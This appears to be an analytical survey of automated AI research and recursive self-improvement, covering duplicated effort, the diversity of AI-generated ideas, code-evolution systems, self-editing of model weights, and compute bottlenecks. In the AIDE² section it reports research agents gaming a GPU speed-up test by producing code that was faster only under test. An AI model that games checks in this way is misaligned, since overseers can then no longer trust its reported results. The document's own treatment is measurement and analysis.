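Prediction therefore shrinks the search by a factor that depends on the predictor's error rate. When good ideas are rare, the number of bad ideas the predictor lets through matters most, because most ideas are bad. If each test takes four weeks and the tests run one after another, a success takes nearly eight years without a predictor, two years with the weaker one, and about nine weeks with the stronger one.

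Current predictors are much closer in accuracy to the weaker predictor. With a predictor that correctly judged 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones, developers would need about 31 tests per success. This is only a rough guide, because choosing between two ideas isn't the same as passing or rejecting one. No predictor in the studies above comes close to rejecting 99% of bad ideas while keeping most of the good ones.

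A second, independent predictor with the same error rates as the weaker one could screen the ideas that passed. This would reduce the number of tests per success from 26 to about seven, but the two predictors together would reject 36% of the good ideas. Two language models trained on the same papers would probably share many mistakes, so they would save fewer tests. Pilot experiments are a more independent check because they provide new evidence about the idea.

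Both predictors in the table reject a fifth of the good ideas. This hardly matters if ideas are easy to generate and the good ones are about equally valuable, since the developer can generate 125 for every 100 she would otherwise have needed, but it matters much more if a few are far more valuable than the rest. A predictor trained on past research may well be least accurate on ideas unlike anything in that research, which could include some of the most valuable ones. A developer could check for this by testing a random sample of the rejected ideas, though this would use up some of the tests she had saved.

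## What duplicated research costs and what variety buys

Two predictors trained on the same papers would probably reject many of the same good ideas, and so would copies of one AI researcher. This is the main argument for redundancy in an industry. Firms that hide their results from each other waste effort repeating work, but they may also be less likely to all make the same mistake.

### The stepping-on-toes penalty

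Economists include the cost of repeated research in their models of growth. Earlier models predicted that growth would speed up as the number of researchers rose, but the record of industrialised countries didn't fit. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that did. In this model,

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The power φ describes how existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. The power λ describes how much researchers step on each other's toes. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas, and if it is 0.75, they produce about 32 times as many.

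These values are illustrative, because nobody has settled how large λ is. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates because they varied so much that it was hard to judge the size of the effect. Part of the difficulty is that as research expands, more people work on the same problems and the easy ideas run out. Either could explain why each researcher produces less.

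### Repeated work and work that has to wait

Even a good estimate of λ might be of little use for predicting the pace of automated research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that formulas like this one break down when the number of researchers becomes very large. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. With a λ of 0.5, the formula implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, and that adding more would keep speeding it up without limit. But he points out that no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

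He therefore adds a ceiling to the model. At any moment, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools that let them work at the same time. One such tool is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Better tools raise the ceiling, which gives three possible cases once AI does all the research:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, an intelligence explosion happens much as the usual models predict.
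- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied which case is the real one.

A single system would get more out of parallel research because its copies could share code and experiment logs, and could each be assigned a different task under one plan. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But the copies would still have to wait when one experiment depends on the result of another.

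Suppose that 100 teams each run a four-week experiment, all adopt the best design, and start again from there. Because they don't share their plans, only 40 of the 100 experiments in each round are different. A single system could make all 100 different, but each round would still take four weeks. If the quality of the designs is normally distributed, the gain per round would rise from about 2.2 standard deviations to 2.5, so eliminating the 60% of work that was duplicated would speed up progress by only about 16%. With the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution (β = 2), where extra tries are worth more, the best result in each round would rise by about 58%.

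Repeated work can also be useful. If a test wrongly rejects a good idea one time in five, testing every idea once loses 20% of the good ones, while two independent tests would both reject only 4% of them. A single system could deliberately repeat its most important tests. But if the error came from a bug in test code that every copy used, all the repeats would give the same wrong answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites earlier research finding that relying on one model can lead to correlated errors.

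### When everyone makes the same mistake

Hall's remedy for a learner trapped by its own bias is a community whose members have different biases. A million copies of one AI would not provide that variety, because they would all start with the same bias. Hall adds that faster and more effective learning requires a stronger bias, so an AI that learned very quickly might be especially likely to get stuck.

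A community can also lose variety by sharing too much. Suppose ten teams are choosing between a familiar training method that improves a model half the time and a new one that actually does so 60% of the time. Each team tries the new method five times and drops it if it succeeds fewer than three times.

If the teams keep their results to themselves, each has a 32% chance of dropping the new method even though it is better, but the chance that all ten drop it is only about one in 100,000. If they pool their 50 results and drop the method if fewer than 25 are successes, the chance of a mistake falls to about 6%. But all ten teams would then drop the method at once, and no one would still be testing it and able to discover the mistake.

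The case for keeping teams apart is weaker than this may suggest. On average, about three of the ten separate teams would be using the worse method, perhaps for years. And pooling is dangerous mainly when the two methods work about equally well. If the new method worked 80% of the time, teams that pooled their results would pick the worse method less than once in a million times.

The teams could also share everything while one of them continues with the method that seems worse, in case it turns out to be better. A single system could assign some of its copies to do this, but it would first have to recognise that it might be wrong, and the copies that decide how much doubt to allow may all be overconfident in the same way. An industry gets the same protection without anyone planning it whenever one firm keeps working on an idea that the others have dropped.

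### How alike AI-generated ideas are

If a single AI system replaced a whole industry, the loss of variety would depend on how similar its copies' ideas were. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a language model generated 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. Software then turned each idea into a list of numbers, compared it with all the earlier ones, and counted it as a duplicate if any similarity score was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates.

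That count may exaggerate the repetition, because each late idea is compared with thousands of earlier ones. If one in 1,000 pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, an idea compared with 4,000 others would have a 98% chance of counting as a duplicate. The result is also two years old. It still shows why rating ideas one at a time isn't enough. Reviewers in the same study gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.8 for ideas from human experts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each seem novel and still follow a handful of templates.

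Different models may produce similar ideas, which would be a problem for the industry too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

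*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) later found this evidence weaker than it looks. It showed that answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang's team had found scores that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people also reuse metaphors, such as comparing time to a river, which dates back to ancient Greece.

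Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five agent frameworks (the software that guides a model through steps such as reading papers and criticising its own drafts). They then measured how far apart the ideas in each area were, with higher numbers meaning more variety. The AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The gap appeared in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics.

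A gap of 7.5% is much less dramatic than 3,800 duplicates in 4,000. The human papers also came from many authors, whose different writing styles may have added to the measured distance. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using a different model closed only about a third of the gap. This suggests that an industry gets some variety from having several models, but less than it gets from different people.

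### A thousand copies and fifty-six researchers

None of these studies measured whether the copies' ideas succeed and fail together, which matters most for finding a good design. Two ideas can be worded similarly even though only one of them works, or look very different and fail for the same reason.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 1,000 copies each have one idea and that the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of ρ. Quality then has a part that all the copies share and a part that differs between them. The shared part raises or lowers every idea equally, so only the other part helps the best idea stand out. If quality is normally distributed,

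expected best of N copies = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of N independent researchers

where both are measured in standard deviations above the average idea.

| Correlation between copies | Expected best of 1,000 ideas | Independent researchers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | about 240 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | about 56 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | about 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | about 4 |

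At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are only as useful as about 56 independent researchers. Adding copies is an inefficient fix, since the system would need roughly 250,000 to match 1,000 independent researchers. It might be able to run that many, but it would still have to find the best of 250,000 ideas.

Better ideas are a much more effective remedy. If the copies' average idea were about one standard deviation better than the researchers' average, their best idea would also be slightly better than the researchers' best. Human researchers aren't independent either, because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. If the correlation between their ideas were 0.25, the best idea from a thousand of them would be about as good as the best from 240 independent researchers.

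The same calculation can compare one system with an industry. Suppose ten firms each run 100 copies of their own model, and the correlation between copies is 0.5 within a firm and zero between firms. The expected best idea is then about 3.0 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3 for a thousand copies of one model and 3.2 for a thousand independent researchers. But if the correlation between firms is 0.4, because they train on similar data, the expected best idea is only about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The industry's advantage therefore depends on how different its models are, and having many firms doesn't guarantee that they differ.

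### Restoring variety inside one system

The easiest way to get more varied ideas is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance.

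Giving each copy a different topic works much better. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models in four areas of AI and computing. A separate model compared each proposal with the ones most similar to it and judged whether they shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan. The table shows how much of the average proposal had no match in those similar proposals, with rarer kinds of match counting for more. The figures are averages over the four areas.

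| Instructions to the copies | Qwen3.8-27B | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name and definition of the research area | 33% | 53% |
| A different topic for each copy | 67% | 80% |
| Different topics, plus access to other copies' earlier proposals | 69% | 81% |

Human papers scored 86%. Access to other copies' work added little once the copies had different topics, but it didn't make their ideas converge either. Giving every copy the same overview of the field didn't help, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it lowered the score from 16% to 14%. These results are fairly good evidence that a single system can reduce repetition by dividing up the work, even if its copies share results.

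The comparison with people somewhat favors the AI. Each group of copies wrote 300 proposals, while the human collections contained between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, so each paper had more chances to match another.

More varied ideas aren't necessarily better, though. Zhong and colleagues asked reviewers to rate some of the proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. For expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, at 47. The six models were not the most capable of 2026, and reviewers' expectations can be wrong. But AI ideas may not compare any better once they are carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an AI or a human expert. The human ideas did better on many measures.

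Training the copies differently could change how they think as well as what they work on. Trammell says that today's copies are much less varied than a human team, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones through fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) and learning from different experiences. This prediction seems plausible because a developer can change a neural network far more easily than a brain.

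A system could also separate its copies into groups that don't see each other's work for a while. Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that a self-improving AI could create "virtual startups" to try more radical changes, though it might take a while to prove the new designs and move the rest of the system over to them. The groups would also repeat some of each other's work, so the system would lose part of its efficiency advantage over an industry. Unlike an industry, though, it could choose which results to withhold and for how long.

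Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure part of this trade-off. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination. Comparing groups of identical copies with groups of copies trained differently would also show how much variety adds to progress.

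## What programs that search for better AI have achieved

Most programs that search for better AI systems now use a language model to propose changes and then test the results. Their gains depend on how good the proposals are and how many the program can test. Researchers can separate these two effects by removing some of the guidance and measuring how much worse the program does. For recursive self-improvement, it also matters whether gains speed up in later rounds. EURISKO, a self-rewriting program from the 1980s, did well at first and then stopped improving.

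### From AlphaEvolve to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The usual method is to show a language model some existing programs, ask it for a better one, run the new program and score it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, works roughly like this, and chooses which programs to show the model based on both their scores and their variety. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (March 2026) is simpler. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly editing one piece of code and keeping each edit that improves the score.

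The simpler method may perform almost as well. Srikanth's team at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, compared the company's agent with autoresearch and five others on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Weco's agent had the highest average score, but the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between runs.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed, so finding a better algorithm doesn't make it better at searching. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by contrast, works on itself by keeping an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It scores the agents on software engineering tasks, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at reprogramming itself. That seems plausible, but designing a good agent may take other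 skills too.

### What happens without selection

Choosing which earlier programs to build on is a large part of what makes these systems complicated. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much it helps. They used nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, such as fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve is not open to outsiders, so they compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind:

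- Random sampling asks the language model for many separate programs and keeps the best one.
- Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It ignores how well each program scored.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their work can run in parallel. However, ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so some of the results may be due to chance.

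Even when programs are sampled at random from a language model, the model's training shapes every one. The experiment therefore shows that using earlier scores added little on these problems, but not that just any source of random programs would have done as well.

Guidance from people seems to have mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for the circle problem include expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni's team tested improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). When the team restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger set of answers, all three of its methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten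 times as large.

AlphaEvolve did much better than the simple methods on one problem, finding how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. It reached 593, against 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues had expected this problem to favour methods that work in steps, because language models tend to build an answer from scratch instead of extending a known one. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a larger budget and more expert help, so its search can't be credited with the whole gap.

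### Lucky scores

A computer can measure a circle packing exactly, but an AI system's score varies from run to run. Gideoni and colleagues also had the programs design scaffolds, which are sequences of language model calls, for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches picked scaffolds that had scored well in three evaluations. On new questions, all of these scaffolds did worse than a simple human-designed one that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. When the researchers tested the scaffolds ten times instead of three, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from random sampling.

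Luck can mislead a search. Suppose that 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 60%, and that each is tested three times on each of 30 questions. If the answers are independent, each scaffold's score has a standard error of about 5 points. The best of the 50 would score about 72% on average, but would average only 60% on new questions. Testing more candidates makes the problem worse, because the highest score is then likely to be even further above the true accuracy.

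Trying more candidates helps much less when the tests are noisy. For AI systems, a search may often do better to spend its budget on testing each candidate more carefully than on trying more of them.

### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues built a system called AIDE² that searches for a better research agent. It changes the agent's harness and leaves the language model inside it alone. Each step works as follows:

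1. An outer agent reads the code of the current research agent, along with the scores of earlier versions, and proposes a rewrite.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a model to predict something accurately, with a fixed budget in dollars for each task.
3. The system scores its solutions on data that the agent never saw.
4. If its average score is higher than the current agent's, it becomes the current agent.

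The fixed budget prevents agents from winning by spending more. The hidden data also matter, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran properly had beaten the current agent on the scores that agents could see.

In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

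The original agent always built on its best solution so far, and its prompts contained the full history of the run. The final agent alternated between five strategies, such as rewriting a solution aggressively or simplifying it, and read only a short summary of what it had tried. The summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some tasks, which left more of the budget for further attempts. These ideas are good but familiar. Many of the rejected proposals, which included restarts and majority votes, were also familiar.

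Srikanth and colleagues report no run in which the outer agent worked without the earlier scores, so it is hard to judge how much those scores helped. Jones's rule for records gives a rough comparison. If 100 agents were independent draws from one distribution, later agents would beat the best so far about four times on average, and seven times or more in roughly one series out of nine. The three runs produced seven, two and four such improvements, so the number of accepted rewrites is about what luck alone would produce. Better evidence has to come from how the agents did on other tasks.

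The table shows their results on four tests that had no influence on which rewrites AIDE² accepted. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
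| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The improvements were real, since they carried over to new tasks, including a kind of weather modelling that was not part of the search. But progress looks more like levelling off than acceleration. On three of the four tests, almost all of the gain came in the first 47 steps. On the fourth, programming contests, the gain after that point was less than half the gain before it.

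A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On the programming contests, with a larger budget, the final agent scored 1,858 running on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, while the original agent scored 1,796 running on the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On the machine-learning contests, the gains were smaller, and the new harness made no clear difference for Fable 5.

Selecting by score could also have taught the agents to cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by asking the agents to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. They counted a result as cheating if the code was faster in the test but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when it ran inside a real training program. By this measure, the original agent cheated in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%. AIDE² also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited.

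### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

Weco's human-built outer agent made all the edits in the eight-day run. Each accepted rewrite became the agent to edit in the next step, but none replaced the outer agent. The run therefore shows that a fixed improver can keep finding improvements for a while, but it does not demonstrate recursive self-improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the self-improved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent. Both started from the same research agent, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck.

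This is the most direct test of recursion among these programs, and it found no clear sign of it. The agent from step 47 had matched or beaten the human-built one on the four tests in the table. If that doesn't make it better at improving agents, using it as the improver won't speed up the loop, and people might as well keep the original improver. The experiment could have missed a small advantage, and Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

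### A model that edits its own weights

Takehi's team had GPT-6 Astra edit much smaller models, whereas Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked a model to edit itself. They used Qwen3.5, an open family of models, mainly the version with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write code to read and change its weights and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original, but it could not use the normal training methods.

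The model's main weakness was that it often failed to stop. In one case it repeated a sentence until it ran out of space, even though it had already found the answer. In one session it compared its internal state during answers that finished with its state during answers that didn't, and worked out the direction u in which the two differed. It then changed two of its weight matrices by the rule

W → W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

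which removes 5% of whatever the matrix adds in that direction. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The reasoning behind the edit had already led to several edits in later layers of the network that mostly made things worse, and only the tests told the model to look elsewhere.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with stricter checks. In five of them, the model withdrew its edits or made none. The first, second and eighth sessions gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the first gain was small enough to be chance. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers. It also reduced the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the gain probably came mostly from finishing more answers and less from better mathematics.

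Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues still describe the model as one that "keeps getting better", with accuracy that only rises over the sessions. Results from any three separate sessions would be in rising order one time in six by chance. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system in which each accepted edit changes the model that writes the next one, as a test of recursion requires.

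Guidance clearly helped in these sessions. The versions of Qwen3.5 with four and nine billion weights mostly added random noise to their own weights. The nine-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. The simple methods did much better on the mathematical problems, presumably because a language model rarely writes complete nonsense, whereas most random changes to a network's weights do harm. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the smaller models were also less able to learn from their tests.

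The number of tests also mattered. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to let each answer run to full length, it ran only five comparisons in its session and withdrew its edit. With shorter answers, it ran 15 and found the edit that gained 1.1 points.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small part of a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found the damage by measuring how far the largest weight in each matrix stood out from the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 163 in any other. But the model also changed 19 healthy matrices, and the repaired copy solved 33% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. If the model had changed only the damaged matrix, the copy would have solved 55%.

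### What testing costs

AIDE² used far more resources to evaluate each rewritten agent than to propose it. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this kind of resource use for agents that improve while they work. They gave two language models a stream of 194 programming and computer tasks and counted the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) used to do the tasks and to improve the agent.

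Three of the methods generate new versions of the agent's skills or harness and test them by rerunning recent tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared these with a much simpler method, in which the model reads about its recent failures after every four tasks and revises a short note of advice to itself. The model uses the revised note from then on without testing whether it helps.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens used, in billions | Share of improvement cost spent on testing |
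|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 | none |
| Short note, untested | 59.2% | 0.95 | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

The note did at least as well as the others with about a third of the tokens. In one part of the study, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its old versions, compared with 182 million for the 89 tasks themselves. About 53% of Meta-Harness's improvement cost also went on versions that no later task used.

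Based on these figures, RRSI's improvement cost would fall by only about 6% if proposing and writing changes became free and the amount of testing stayed the same. To save more, a cleverer proposer would have to reduce the number of tests, as a good predictor does.

The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in token use. Zhang and colleagues used one order of tasks and did not repeat the runs. On one set of 89 tasks, the note beat Meta-Harness by one task. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost. For Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, about 98% of the tokens used for improvement were text the model read, and providers often charge less for reading than for writing, especially when the model has read the same text before.

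Testing is still necessary. The note works because the capable language model that writes it can usually tell from a record of a failure what went wrong. Zhang's team also supplied the model with the true result of every task. An untested change to a network's weights would be much more dangerous, as the nine-billion-parameter model's edit shows.

### How many tries each program needed

The programs differ enormously in how many candidates they could afford.

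| Program | What proposes the changes | How it tests them | Candidates | Gain | With less guidance or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 models | Exact mathematical score | 500–800 rounds per problem | Matches or beats AlphaEvolve on 3 of 9 problems | Random sampling does as well or better on 4 of 9 |
| AIDE² | Human-built agent using Claude Opus 4.7 | Hidden scores on research tasks | 99 rewrites | 0.703 to 0.778 | No comparison reported |
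| Self-rewriting | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | Practice problems, then reserved ones | 8 sessions with up to 20 runs each | 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session | Smaller models that added noise broke themselves |
| Meta-Harness | The model that does the tasks | Runs recent tasks again | Up to 43 updates per model | 54.5% to 57.1% | An untested note reaches 59.2% |

Each round of ShinkaEvolve cost between 2.5 and 4 cents. At that price, most tries can fail, and it hardly matters how they are chosen. AIDE² completed about 12 rewrites a day. If only one random rewrite in 1,000 were any good, finding one would have taken nearly three months, so AIDE² had to depend on an outer agent with a lot of existing knowledge about designing agents. A full training run of a leading model costs far more than a try in either system, so a search that needed such runs could afford even fewer poor guesses.

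The language model supplies much of the guidance in every row, which may be why the proposals so often recombine known methods, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. This may also explain why the gains level off. Once a program has tried the good ideas its language model can already propose, further gains require either a better model or results that add new information.

### Research with no single score

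All of these programs were trying to improve a numerical score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improvement systems and found that 69% of them use automatic checks to measure their progress, such as software tests or a list of correct answers. Much of AI research has no such score. For example, a researcher who asks why a training method works has to decide what to measure, and may find out only at the end whether the measurement answered the question.

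*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions used two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors then graded the results.

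The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question. They could build and run experiments, so the number of attempts doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They had no score they could use to detect experiments that ran correctly but didn't help answer the question.

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that succeeded half the time would still fail on both one time in four. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so they might have been slow to see the value of a different approach. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent that can improve a score can already do research.

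## Whether ideas or experiments limit AI research

The agents in the NeurIPS test seemed to lack judgement more than computing power. A much better AI researcher would have plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them on. If thinking became abundant while experimental compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) stayed fixed, the pace of progress would depend on how well thinking could replace compute.

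### A hundred times the thinking

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A higher number means easier replacement. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

Suppose that thinking, L, and experimental compute, K, have equal weight. A standard formula for the research effort they produce together is

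effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). Both inputs start at 1, and then thinking rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and effort is 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2. The table gives the results for other values.

| Elasticity | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
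|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 22 | about 1,430 | about 129,000 | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of compute always caps the speed-up eventually. But the cap rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, reaching 512-fold at 0.9, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large speed-up before a lack of experiments stopped it.

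The result also depends on the weights given to compute and thinking. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies effort by only 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 4.6 at an elasticity of 1. The penalty for parallel research would further reduce the gain in progress.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer has to divide its chips between those systems and their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, it is hard to tell how much compute this took from experiments.

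### Where the compute goes

Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. "Experiments" here means all training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese developers were similar.

OpenAI used about nine times as much compute finding out what to build as building it. This is good evidence that experiments are valuable, but a developer with better judgement might need far fewer experiments, so it is weak evidence that nothing can replace them.

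### Two answers from the same data

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity produced two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

They assumed that each firm chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. If wages double relative to the price of compute, such a firm will use 2^σ times as much compute per employee, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. That is 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, but about six times as much if σ is 2.58.

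Their first specification uses the raw quantity of research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace compute. The second uses the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its leading models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is almost useless without extra experiments.

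The answers differ because compute became cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls by 90% but a leading model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Over the period, spending on compute grew relative to spending on wages. In the first specification, firms bought more compute when its price fell, as they would if it could replace people. In the second, they spent more on experiments even though these had become more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that firms couldn't do without them.

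The data can't show which specification is right. Firms didn't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's estimate for the same year implies that research compute was about nine times training compute, although the two may define research differently. Even an error this large wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, because it would only shift the fitted line up or down. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is more sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments a firm could run never changed.

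The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below 1, where there is a ceiling.

### Returns to research effort

Even if thinking could replace experiments perfectly, progress might still slow down as ideas became harder to find. Researchers describe this with the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

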